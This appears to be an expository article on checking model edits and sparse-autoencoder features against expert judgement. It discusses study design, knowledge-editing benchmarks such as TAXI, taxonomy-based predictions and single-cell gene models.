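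Experience can make a large difference in a task that specialists do practise. Anriot and colleagues tested 652 physicians on skin photographs in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (2026). Each test had 100 cases, drawn from a collection that included rare and atypical growths. Average accuracy across nine kinds of diagnosis was 59.1% for physicians with less than a year of experience and 74.2% for those with more than ten years, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. An image-only AI model scored 72.2%.

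The order changed when the question was whether a growth was malignant. The same model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malignant and harmless growths) of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians, though the most experienced physicians still missed the fewest cancers. "Expert dermatologist" is therefore too broad a description of a judge, because the best choice depends on the question, the patients, and which mistakes matter. Most of the physicians were French and the images underrepresented darker skin, according to *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026).

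Years of experience only roughly indicate how accurate an expert is. Researchers can give each expert a short test with known answers, using the kind of images that will appear in the experiment. They can then report each expert's score beside the results, or give more weight to answers from the more accurate experts.

### Commit first, then look

An expert should write down a prediction before anyone runs the edit. This settles what counts as a success and prevents the model's answer from influencing the expert's judgement. For the blue jay, the ornithologist would see the original photograph and the name of the concept, then list the species that would count as a success and, ideally, some that would count as a failure.

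The best-known form of this influence is anchoring. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and then asking them to estimate the average cost. Kahneman and Klein would expect estimates about $35,000 lower if the first question mentioned $30,000 instead. People in such experiments confidently deny that the first number affected them, so asking experts to ignore the model's answer is unlikely to work.

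Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether it matters if people see an AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis. The participants were 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Some gave a diagnosis and then saw the AI's suggestion. Others saw the suggestion first, answered, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they saw its suggestion first.

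The effect on physicians is less certain than that summary suggests. Final accuracy over all cases did not differ between the two orders. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who got every case wrong when the AI was wrong. Showing the suggestion first raised their share by 19 points among physicians who received explanations from a language model, the largest rise for any type of explanation. But the 153 physicians were split among eight conditions, about 19 in each, so 19 points is only about four people. Among the public, the average rise was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

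Explanations had a clearer effect on the public. Wrong suggestions lowered the public's accuracy by 14.6 points when shown with only a confidence score and by 21.1 points when a language model explained them. Physicians' final decisions hardly changed when the AI was wrong, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. The difficulty of the physicians' task may be part of the reason. Without help, they named the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change.

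Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The benefit may be modest, but doing the same in a test of model edits takes very little extra effort, because experts can write down their predictions before there are any results.

### Blinding and order

Experts should judge the results without knowing which ones came from the real edit, what the researchers named the feature, or what other judges thought. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), two volunteers with no role in the experiments rated 180 language-model answers, some steered and some not, from 0 to 10. They also recorded the passage that supported each rating, so others could check their reasons. When their ratings differed by three points or more, which happened 17 times, an author settled the disagreement without knowing the model, the strength of steering, or the automated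 score.

The human check in *Many Are My Names* (2026) was less strict. Annotators read an automated judge's note describing a particular effect before deciding whether steering had produced it. They agreed with each other 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. Some of that agreement may have come from reading the same note. Kappa can't correct for this because it adjusts only for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator gives each answer.

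Randomizing the order of the real and sham edits prevents experts from identifying the real one by its position. If it always appears on the left, or always after the sham, an expert may notice the pattern without meaning to. Choung and colleagues checked how often each chemist chose the molecule on one side of the screen and found no clear preference. Researchers can also repeat some items later in the test, as in *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, where participants judged the same 20 pairs of bumblebee pictures in three successive blocks.

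Experts should also be free to say they can't tell. Colgan and colleagues' expert declined to name a species for 7.6% of the photographed bees, most often when the bee was wet or important parts weren't visible. Forcing an answer would have added guesses to the labels. With edited images, a high rate of "can't tell" might mean the edits damaged the pictures.

### Shams and strengths

Experts need sham edits to compare with the real ones, and need to see the real edit at more than one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model that seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When they raised the feature moderately, the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, although only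 a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the model gave no disclaimers.

An expert who saw only one of these settings would have described only one of the effects. Very strong edits can also make the output too poor to judge. Labarta and colleagues describe a study by Diallo and others in which 190 people rated the emotion and clarity of text steered at eight strengths. Steering made the intended emotions more noticeable, but past a certain strength it also made the text less coherent. It makes sense to show experts a weak, a medium and a strong version, and to ask about quality separately from meaning.

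In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so a test should include unedited outputs as well as shams. Random directions can also cause different damage from the edit being tested. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together, 7 of 72 answers contained placeholder text in place of real content, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount.

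An expert might therefore learn to recognise real edits by their typical damage, even if the features are mislabelled. A harder sham would suppress a different SAE feature by a similar amount. A crest feature would be a good choice for the blue jay, because an ornithologist who can tell the two edits apart must be responding to more than general damage.

### Open descriptions before a checklist

Researchers should ask the expert to describe what changed before offering any list of concepts. A checklist that includes "less blue" suggests an answer that the expert might not have thought of. Xu and colleagues suggest that explanations influenced the public in their study in a similar way, since mentioning an "irregular border" can make an ambiguous border look irregular. Someone who doesn't know which name the researchers chose for the feature can later compare the expert's description with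 several possible names, including that one.

Open questions have a weakness too, because experts can't always describe what they noticed. The nurses who recognised infections early couldn't at first explain how. Interviewers learned more by asking about particular babies, and some of the signs the nurses then described were not yet in the medical literature. A checklist given after the open description can help experts recall such details, but researchers should record the two sets of answers separately.

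### A forced-choice test

A forced-choice test combines most of these precautions in one question. Suppose researchers collect 30 photographs of blue birds and apply both the real edit and a sham edit to each. An ornithologist sees each original photograph with the two replacement species in random order, and chooses the species that better fits the bird without its blue. The ornithologist picks the real edit's result in 21 of the 30 pairs.

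Guessing would give 15 on average. The probability of 21 or more by guessing is

p = [C(30,21) + C(30,22) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.02

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 30. This is a one-sided p-value, which is appropriate if the researchers said beforehand that they expected the real edit to win. The result is fairly good evidence that the ornithologist could tell the two apart.

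The test gives only a rough estimate of how well the ornithologist can pick out the real edit. The 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 52% to 83%. If an expert either recognises the real edit or guesses, a rate of 70% means recognising it in 40% of pairs and guessing correctly in half of the rest. A test of this size can also miss a real effect. Even if the true rate were 70%, the ornithologist would pick fewer than 20 real edits about 27% of the time, too few to reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

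The 30 pairs need to be reasonably independent. If three ornithologists each judge the same ten pairs, they give 30 answers, but one misleading photograph could affect three of them. Thirty photographs of blue jays would mostly show what the edit does to blue jays.

If the sham edit leaves the label as "Blue Jay", the ornithologist can tell which edit is real because only that one changed the label. The researchers could use only pairs in which both edits changed the label, and report separately how often the sham left it unchanged.

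### When experts disagree about the answer

Careful questions help less in a field whose experts don't agree on what a good answer is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. There is no quick way to find out which proposals are good, so they used the preferences of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

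Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Before discussion, their preferences between proposals matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. After discussion, the judgements that researchers marked as strongly confident matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any one proposal appeared. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

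Discussion alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Across all levels of confidence, agreement with the other pair was 53% before discussion and 49% after it. It rose only for strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% is based on just 65 comparisons. Comparing across pairs was sensible, because two people who have just discussed a proposal no longer give independent opinions.

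The 77% figure is uncertain because Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people for many of the 92 pairs, where no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. Agreement was 83% among the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both. Both figures come from pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear preference, so they are weak evidence of how often researchers would agree on closer decisions.

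Each label comes from one confident researcher. When a second researcher checked a label, the two agreed 77% of the time. If every pair had a correct answer, and both researchers were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, each would be right about 87% of the time. A model that always chose the better proposal would then score about 87%. The best model in the original test, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, so label errors alone are unlikely to explain its result. But they make small differences between models hard to interpret, especially with only 92 pairs.

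Some of the disagreement was avoidable. In 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. More time would probably help with both problems.

It would help less with the most common causes of disagreement. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Running some of the proposed experiments could settle the factual disagreements. Disagreements about weighting may have no correct answer, and a model that matches the labels in those cases has predicted one researcher's preferences.

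## Taxonomy as a check on edits

Zoologists agree on how to classify most familiar animals, and knowing an animal's group lets people infer many of its traits. Someone who has never seen a korat can infer that it has fur and claws after learning that it is a kind of cat. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) gives a standard example from psychology, in which people who hear that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too but are much less sure about whales.

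This makes classification a demanding test of an edit. If researchers change only the group that a model assigns to an animal, dozens of other answers should also change, even though the researchers didn't train the model on any of them. The blue jay edit produced one new label to judge. Moving an animal into a new group might produce ten predictions, and a model that guessed among four options for each would get all ten right about once in a million attempts. In practice the predictions overlap, because a model that predicts that an animal lives in water will probably also predict that it swims. Ten correct answers may therefore count as only four or five independent ones.

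### What should change and what should stay

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, turned this idea into a benchmark. Each group c has a list of properties, p(c). An edit moves a subject, such as a cobra, from its old group c to a new group c*, and two measures score the result:

consistency = share of correct answers about p(c*) \ p(c)

invariance = share of correct answers about p(c*) ∩ p(c)

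The model's answers should change for properties that the new group has and the old one lacks, p(c*) \ p(c), and stay the same for properties that both groups share, p(c*) ∩ p(c).

The published lists of animal properties show how this works for a cobra.

| Edit | Should change | Should stay |
|---|---|---|
| A cobra is a dog | Has fur, has four legs, barks, walks, likes to fetch, is a mammal, is domesticated, is kept as a pet, is born in a litter, has puppies | Nothing |
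| A cobra is a fish | Has fins, swims, can swim, lives in water, is caught and eaten | Has scales, has no legs, hatches from an egg, is wild |

Dogs and snakes share no listed properties, so the edit "a cobra is a dog" provides ten tests of consistency but none of invariance, while the fish edit tests both.

Neither measure covers facts about the cobra itself, such as its hood. An edit that made the model treat "cobra" as another name for a trout could score perfectly on both, even though it had erased all the model's information about cobras.

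### What TAXI found

TAXI contains 976 edits and 11,120 multiple-choice questions about animals, plants, foods, drinks, musical instruments and vehicles. Powell and colleagues tested three ways of editing Llama-2 7B, a small model Meta released in 2023. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the new statement, and ROME rewrites selected weights. The third method adds a sentence such as "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog" to the start of the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

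| | Edit success | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| ROME | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| New fact in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 19 lay participants | not measured | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Edit success is how often the model names the new group. Fine-tuning almost always achieved this, but its consistency was no better than the score of about 0.25 expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model had learned to label a cobra as a dog, but little else. The unedited model scored below chance on consistency because it tended to choose the subject's old properties, which were correct before the edit but count as wrong on this test.

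ROME scored 0.76 on invariance, but the unedited model scored 0.78, so ROME's consistency is the more informative result. Some of the shortfall in consistency comes from edits that failed outright. If consistency stayed at the unedited model's 0.14 after those edits, it averaged about 0.51 after the successful ones. So even when ROME changed the group, the model drew roughly half of the conclusions that should follow.

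The edits also worked in only one direction. ROME's edit success fell from 0.78 to 0.10 when the questions were reversed, as in "One type of cow is a…". In a taxonomy, "a Labrador is a cow" and "one type of cow is a Labrador" express the same membership. A model that produces one but not the other has learned something closer to a way of completing a sentence than to the membership itself.

The human and model scores in the table are not fully comparable. Participants read instructions explaining that an imagined fish inherits the properties of fish, with scales and swimming as examples, while the model edited with ROME got no such explanation. The fairest comparison is with the prompt method, which also asked the model to imagine, and there the model still scored only 0.47 against 0.86 for humans. A current frontier model would probably do much better with the same prompt. That would be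 evidence about its reasoning, but it wouldn't show whether a change to its weights spreads in the same way.

### Everyday knowledge and specialist knowledge

The 19 participants were members of the public, and the questions didn't require expert knowledge. Powell and colleagues chose everyday categories so that the right answers would be obvious, though a specialist would still object to a few of those answers.

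The TAXI benchmark lists "hatched from an egg" as a property of snakes, but two of its four snakes, the copperhead and the Gaboon viper, give birth to live young. If an edit turns a copperhead into a bird, TAXI counts hatching from an egg as a property that should stay the same, although a model that correctly described copperheads before the edit would have to change its answer. The list for bees includes making honey, which leafcutter bees (*Megachile*) don't do. The list for cats omits "is a mammal", so under the set notation, being a mammal counts as a new property when an edit turns a Siamese into a dog.

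These errors affect too few questions to explain ROME's score, but they mean that TAXI measures agreement with common beliefs about animals. That is a reasonable goal for an edited model. An editing method that did well on TAXI might still fail on distinctions that matter to a herpetologist.

### What newer benchmarks show

Researchers have since tested larger models on many more kinds of fact, and weight edits still carry over poorly to related facts. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 311,000 test entries across 25 subject areas, built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The table shows its results for Llama 3.1 8B. AlphaEdit is a newer weight-editing method designed to disturb other knowledge less.

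| | Edited fact | Related questions | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| New fact in the prompt, with examples | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

ROME taught the model many of the facts but did not improve its answers to related questions. On an older model, GPT-J, it did raise the score for related questions, from 33.0 to 45.3. Putting the fact in the prompt worked far better on related questions but also changed more unrelated answers. A method that hardly spreads an edit will leave most other answers unchanged, so a high score in the last column means little without a high score in the middle one.

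Results on RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts that an edit should or shouldn't affect, are similar. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for five weight-editing methods on GPT-J. Of the facts that should have changed, 62.5% did, but the edits also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) reports scores for 100 edits on Qwen2.5-7B. ROME scored 0.145 and AlphaEdit 0.168, compared with 0.152 for the unedited model and 0.438 when the prompt supplied the fact.

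Absolute scores differ widely between the two studies. For ROME on GPT-J, Huang and colleagues report that 60.5% of the relevant facts changed, while Singh reports an overall score of 0.13. The difference probably comes from how the researchers chose and scored the questions. Comparing an editor with the unedited model within one study is safer than comparing editors across studies.

Singh also found that some popular benchmarks can't detect an edit that spreads too far. None of 1,689 questions from three of them required ignoring the edit to answer correctly, so an editor that applied its new fact to everything would not lose points. TAXI's invariance questions have limits, but they do include answers that should not change after an edit.

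#### Consequences that don't really follow

The consequences a benchmark tests must also follow from the edit. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou et al., 2026) used software to find regularities in a database and turned them into questions. It reports performance gaps of up to 24% between edited facts and the facts they should imply, though only on GPT-2 models, which are very old and answered few of the direct questions correctly. One example changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship to Australian and expects her husband's nationality to change too, because spouses usually share one. A genealogist would reject that inference, and a model that kept the husband British would be right. Group membership is a better basis for predictions, because zoologists can say which properties hold for every member and which only for most.

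#### Edits at different levels

An edit near the top of a taxonomy should affect more entries than one at the bottom. A new fact about birds should change what the model says about robins, while a new fact about robins should leave its answers about ducks alone. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) edited facts in 13 models at the top, middle and bottom of hierarchies in biology and three other subjects. Edits at the bottom came close to perfect accuracy with few examples, while edits at the top had a lower maximum accuracy. Editing often altered neighbouring facts as well, mainly at higher levels according to the paper's summary of findings but at lower levels according to its results section. GPT-4o created the hierarchies and sorted the entries into levels, so the biology results test agreement with a taxonomy produced by another language model.

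#### Training on documents

Training a model on many documents that treat the new fact as true has worked better than rewriting selected weights. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents for each false fact, mixed with ordinary web text. For example, they taught the model that cakes bake at 450°F, then asked it about safety rules in bakery kitchens. The facts learned this way often carried over to such indirect questions, while AlphaEdit's changes to selected weights did not.

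The comparison with TAXI is loose because TAXI's edits mention only the new group, while the documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications. The model may therefore have read a few of the conclusions it later appeared to draw.

The method was also less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied it in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The edit "a cobra is a dog" is at least as implausible. Some of the inconsistency in TAXI may therefore come from the choice of edits, and a plausible reclassification would be a fairer test.

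In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger avoided training a new model for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. The model then treated new facts in the tag as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. On questions about a fact's consequences, it came close to models trained on a single fact, except for events after its training data ended. It was more likely to abandon a fact when a question assumed the opposite.

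### Features that separate a species from its genus

All of these tests use facts that most adults know or can look up. Taxonomists also know which small differences separate one species from its close relatives. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) used species labels to look for features that represent those differences.

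They trained an SAE on photographs from BIOSCAN-5M, a collection of insects and some other small arthropods. For each feature z, they calculated its share of all the feature activations in a species, f_s(z), and in the genus that the species belongs to, f_g(z). They kept a feature for that species if both shares exceeded a threshold and

f_s(z) > f_g(z)

They then drew red boxes around the parts of each photograph where the chosen features were active, and a vision-language model described what was in the boxes. This produced about 80,000 descriptions of 19,000 images, covering 736 species.

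Three specialists rated samples of 30 descriptions from 1 to 5. Descriptions averaged 3.15 when the language model saw three photographs of a species without boxes, and 3.91 when the photographs had boxes. The improvement is probably real, but the features may not account for all of it. Without boxes, the model described the head, thorax, abdomen and legs, and could make a mistake about any of them, whereas with boxes it often described a single part. The raters had all co-authored the study and could presumably tell the two kinds of description apart by their length.

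The ratings measured accuracy, which is easier to achieve than describing what sets a species apart. The scoring guide gives "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented" as an example of a description that deserves 5 out of 5. This may be accurate, but it would fit thousands of species, so an entomologist couldn't use it to identify any of them. The selection rule helps explain this, because a feature only has to be reasonably common in the genus and slightly more common in the species than in the genus as a whole.

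Pahuja and colleagues also used the descriptions to train BioCLIP, a model that matches pictures of organisms with text. Its accuracy on field photographs of insects rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. Training on the same collection with species names alone raised it to 39.6%, so the descriptions added only 0.3 percentage points.

None of this tests an edit, since nobody changed a feature and reran a classifier. The features were also selected using species labels, so their differences between species aren't independent evidence that they represent what taxonomists look for. The ratings are somewhat more independent, because the labels didn't determine whether a leg was really brown.

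Features that represent insect traits would be a good starting point for testing edits, because entomologists wrote down many of the predictions before anyone ran an edit. An identification key is a series of choices, such as whether the hind leg has a pale band, that leads a reader to a species. If a feature represents the band, suppressing it should move a classifier's answer to the species on the other side of that choice. An entomologist would need to leave out the choices that depend on details a photograph doesn't show.

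### Which taxonomy is the truth?

A taxonomic key is designed to identify specimens, and it may group species that aren't closely related. The same animal can belong to different groups depending on whether it is classified by folk name, body form or ancestry.

For example, researchers could edit a language model to attribute an invented enzyme to the thylacine, an extinct Australian predator, and then ask the model which other animals have the enzyme.

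| Basis of the grouping | Reason | Animal that should gain the enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| Common name | Many people call it the Tasmanian tiger | Tiger |
| Body form | Its skull and build resemble a wolf's | Wolf |
| Ancestry | It was a marsupial | Tasmanian devil |

For an enzyme, ancestry is the best guide, because animals inherit enzymes from their ancestors. If the invented property were a way of running, body form would be a better guide, and a wolf would be a sensible answer. The name "Tasmanian tiger" matters mainly for understanding what people mean by it. That name could also mislead the model, so the researchers should use "thylacine" in the edit and in the questions.

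Language models seem to use both taxonomy and similarity to group things. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, found that models were more likely to pass a new property from one category to another when the two were both taxonomically related and very similar. In most familiar cases relatives also look alike, so an edit that spreads from robins to sparrows can't show whether the model followed taxonomy or similarity. Animals like the thylacine, a marsupial that looks like a wolf, can help separate the two.

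A model's groupings depend on its training text. Sobotka and colleagues showed this by inventing eight creatures with nonsense names, arranging them in a tree and training language models on sentences about their properties. Creatures on the same branch shared more properties, but no sentence mentioned the branches. When the training text gave one creature a new property, the models assigned that property to the creature's nearest neighbour with higher probability than they assigned it properties from other branches. This difference disappeared when the training text lacked the shared properties.

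#### When falcons left the hawks

Taxonomists revise their classifications, which gives researchers plausible edits with documented consequences. Ornithologists long classified falcons with hawks and eagles, which have similar hooked beaks and talons. In the 2000s, DNA comparisons showed that falcons are more closely related to parrots and songbirds, and ornithologists moved hawks and eagles into a separate order.

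Suppose a language model still has the old classification, and researchers edit it to treat falcons as closer relatives of parrots than of hawks. Its answers about which birds are the falcon's nearest relatives and which have the most similar DNA should change, but its answers about the falcon's beak, talons, prey and speed should stay the same.

Scoring this edit as TAXI does would give the wrong result, because it would require the model to attribute the everyday properties of parrots to falcons, such as eating seeds and imitating speech. In TAXI, people imagine that an animal has changed group and work out its properties. Ornithologists instead used what they had learned about falcons to choose the group, so nothing already known about the birds had to change.

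Luo and colleagues mention Pluto as an update that spread through textbooks. When astronomers reclassified it as a dwarf planet in 2006, the number of planets fell to eight and Mercury became the smallest, but Pluto's orbit, size and moons stayed the same. A test based on a real reclassification therefore needs many more invariance questions than TAXI has, and a specialist to decide which answers should change and which should not.

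For an image classifier, the old grouping of falcons with hawks may still be the right standard, because a photograph shows a bird's beak and talons but not its DNA. If researchers suppress a feature for a falcon marking and the label changes to hawk, an ornithologist should accept that as a sensible result about appearance. The same answer would be wrong if a language model gave it when asked about the falcon's closest relatives. Researchers therefore need to choose both the taxonomy and the prediction before they run the edit.

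The wording of the questions also matters. When Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one grouping of their creatures and then on a conflicting one, the old grouping faded, but the models learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old. Repeated examples in the prompt could also override the grouping learned in training, so a list of questions that keeps mentioning falcons beside hawks and eagles might bring back the old classification and make the edit appear to have failed. Asking about each bird in a separate prompt would avoid this.

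## Genes, proteins and cells: database labels against laboratory experiments

Cell biologists can switch off one gene in living cells and measure the activity of thousands of others, whereas taxonomists can't turn one species into another to see what else changes. Researchers can therefore check a model edit against both the labels that specialists have given genes in databases and the measured effects of switching genes off. The two checks have given very different results.

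A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies for each gene in thousands of individual cells. Geneformer and scGPT, two widely used models, each learned from roughly 30 million such cells by predicting hidden genes from visible ones. Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives each gene with its level of activity. Their training didn't specify which genes control which.

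### How a feature gets a database label

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of both models, which gave 82,525 active features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. For each feature, Kendiukhov checked the 20 genes with the highest average activation for overlap with five databases. Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome group genes by process or pathway, and STRING records which proteins interact. TRRUST lists transcription factors, which are proteins that turn genes up or down, and the genes each one controls.

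Some overlap happens by luck. Suppose N genes could have made the list, K of them belong to a pathway, and the list has n genes. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that at least x of the listed genes belong to the pathway by chance:

P = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), for i from x to n

A list of 20 genes drawn at random from 10,000 will share an average of 0.2 genes with a pathway of 100. The probability of sharing three or more is about 0.001, but a feature compared with 5,000 pathways of that size would have about five such overlaps by chance.

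Kendiukhov corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the p-values from all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the k matches with the smallest p-values. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted matches should then be false. After the correction, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's had at least one label.

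The correction accounts for the number of tests, but not for the assumption behind each one. Fisher's test compares a list with genes drawn at random, but genes don't vary in activity independently. When a cell divides, dozens of genes for division become active together. Any method that groups genes by their activity will therefore produce lists that match "cell division", and researchers produced such lists with simple statistics long before foundation models existed.

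Comparisons with other directions in the same model are more informative. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that about 64% of SAE features in the model AIDO.Cell had a significant Gene Ontology label, compared with about 34% of the model's raw activations. The SAE clearly helped, but about a third of the raw activations also got a label, so the test for a label is not very demanding.

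Labels may also reflect how the data was collected. Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) found in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* that features and other readouts of these models can track how common a gene is or the sequencing depth, which is how much RNA the machine detected in a cell. A feature for commonly detected genes could easily match the label "protein production", because cells make a lot of RNA from the genes involved in it.

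Nearly all of Geneformer's 336,067 matches were to processes and pathways. Only 2,222 (0.7%) were to the known targets of a transcription factor. TRRUST is incomplete, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, the labels mostly describe which genes work together and contain little about which genes control others.

### What an immunologist added

A specialist can recognise things that a database has no entry for. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) asked one immunologist to interpret 20 randomly chosen SAE features and 20 ordinary neurons from each of two models, scGPT and scVI, without telling the immunologist which were which.

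To show the immunologist which genes mattered, they used an intervention on the input. They took a cell that activated the feature and found similar cells that didn't. They then replaced one gene's activity at a time with its value in the similar cell, and measured how far the feature fell:

score of gene g = feature value in the original cell − feature value after replacing g

Scoring genes by the effect of replacing them is better than listing the genes that are active alongside the feature, because a gene whose replacement changes nothing scores zero. Replacing the highest-scoring genes reduced the feature's activation more than replacing the genes that differed most between the two groups of cells.

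The immunologist could interpret more of the SAE features than of the neurons, and the features also did better in Gene Ontology enrichment. The immunologist's labels were sometimes more specific than the database's. For one scVI feature, the immunologist wrote "plasmacytoid dendritic cells", a rare type of immune cell, while the best database match was "positive regulation of immune response". The immunologist also noted some genes that didn't fit.

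Nearly half of the SAE features had no interpretation from either the expert or the database, partly because many genes have no label to match. Gene Ontology assigned no process to 5,113 of the 8,000 genes that scVI uses, or to 270 of the 1,200 that scGPT uses. Claye and colleagues call the resulting bias a "streetlight effect", after the person who looks for lost keys only where there is light.

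Random selection and blinding make this a fairer test than hand-picked examples would be, but the sample is small. If an expert could interpret half of 20 features, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 30% to 70%. Only one immunologist judged the features, so we can't tell whether another would have given the same names. The study tested whether the features were recognisable but didn't test what they do, because Claye and colleagues didn't steer any of them.

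### Ablating the labelled features

Kendiukhov did test what labelled features do. For 50 richly labelled features at layer 11 of Geneformer, the experiment set each feature to zero in 200 cells and ran the rest of the model. The specificity ratio compares the change in the model's output at genes that share the feature's label with the change at all other genes:

specificity = |average change at labelled genes| / |average change at other genes|

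A ratio of 1 means the edit affected both groups equally. The median was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. A high ratio can arise in very different ways, as three examples show.

| Feature's label | Change at labelled genes | Change at other genes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative regulation of cell differentiation | −0.208 | +0.002 | 114.5 |
| Golgi vesicle transport | −0.056 | −0.002 | 25.4 |
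| Mitotic spindle microtubules | −2.799 | −0.367 | 7.6 |

The differentiation feature has the highest ratio of all 50 features, but its effect on its labelled genes was less than a tenth of the spindle feature's. Its ratio is high because the average change in other genes was almost zero. Increases and decreases cancel in that average, so an edit that disturbed many of those genes in both directions could still look very specific. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid this.

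The ratio is also partly circular. A feature gets its label from the genes that activate it most, so setting it to zero removes the most activation at those genes and directly removes nothing where the feature was already zero. One would therefore expect a ratio above 1 even if the label described the feature only loosely. A stricter test would count only labelled genes that were not among the 20 used to choose the label, and compare the result with ablations of other features that are active on the same genes.

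A smaller problem with the edit is that Kendiukhov doesn't mention adding back the SAE's reconstruction error, which was 18.4% of the variance at that layer and may account for some of the measured change.

The same experiment at layer 7 of scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, and none of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. Kendiukhov suspects a fault in the set-up, because the original activity levels were missing and every gene received a stand-in value of 1.0.

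That explanation is plausible but untested. Zhang, Yang and Li also gave every detected gene in a cell the same value, and scGPT's representations remained almost as useful for identifying cell types. With all the available labels, accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 points. This suggests scGPT can do a lot without real activity levels, although identifying a cell's type is easier than predicting the activity of particular genes. Repeating the ablations with real values would show whether the explanation is correct.

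Choosing the best-labelled features may also affect the result. A later study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), traced the effects of all 4,065 regularly active features at layer 5 of Geneformer. Of the 20 features that influenced the most others, eight (40%) had no label. That is close to the 46% of all the features that had no label, although Kendiukhov presents the two figures as a sharp contrast. Labelled features seem to be about as influential as the rest, but a study limited to them still leaves out nearly half of the features the model uses.

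### The gene-silencing test

For an experimental check, Kendiukhov used data from a large study by Replogle and others. They silenced thousands of genes, one per cell, in the human leukaemia cell line K562, using CRISPR interference, which blocks a gene from being copied into RNA.

The test took 100 silenced genes, 48 of them transcription factors with targets listed in TRRUST, and worked as follows:

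1. Give Geneformer 20 real cells in which the gene was silenced.
2. Find the features at layer 11 that changed significantly compared with untreated cells.
3. Take the top genes of those features.
4. Test whether they include more of the transcription factor's known targets than chance would explain.

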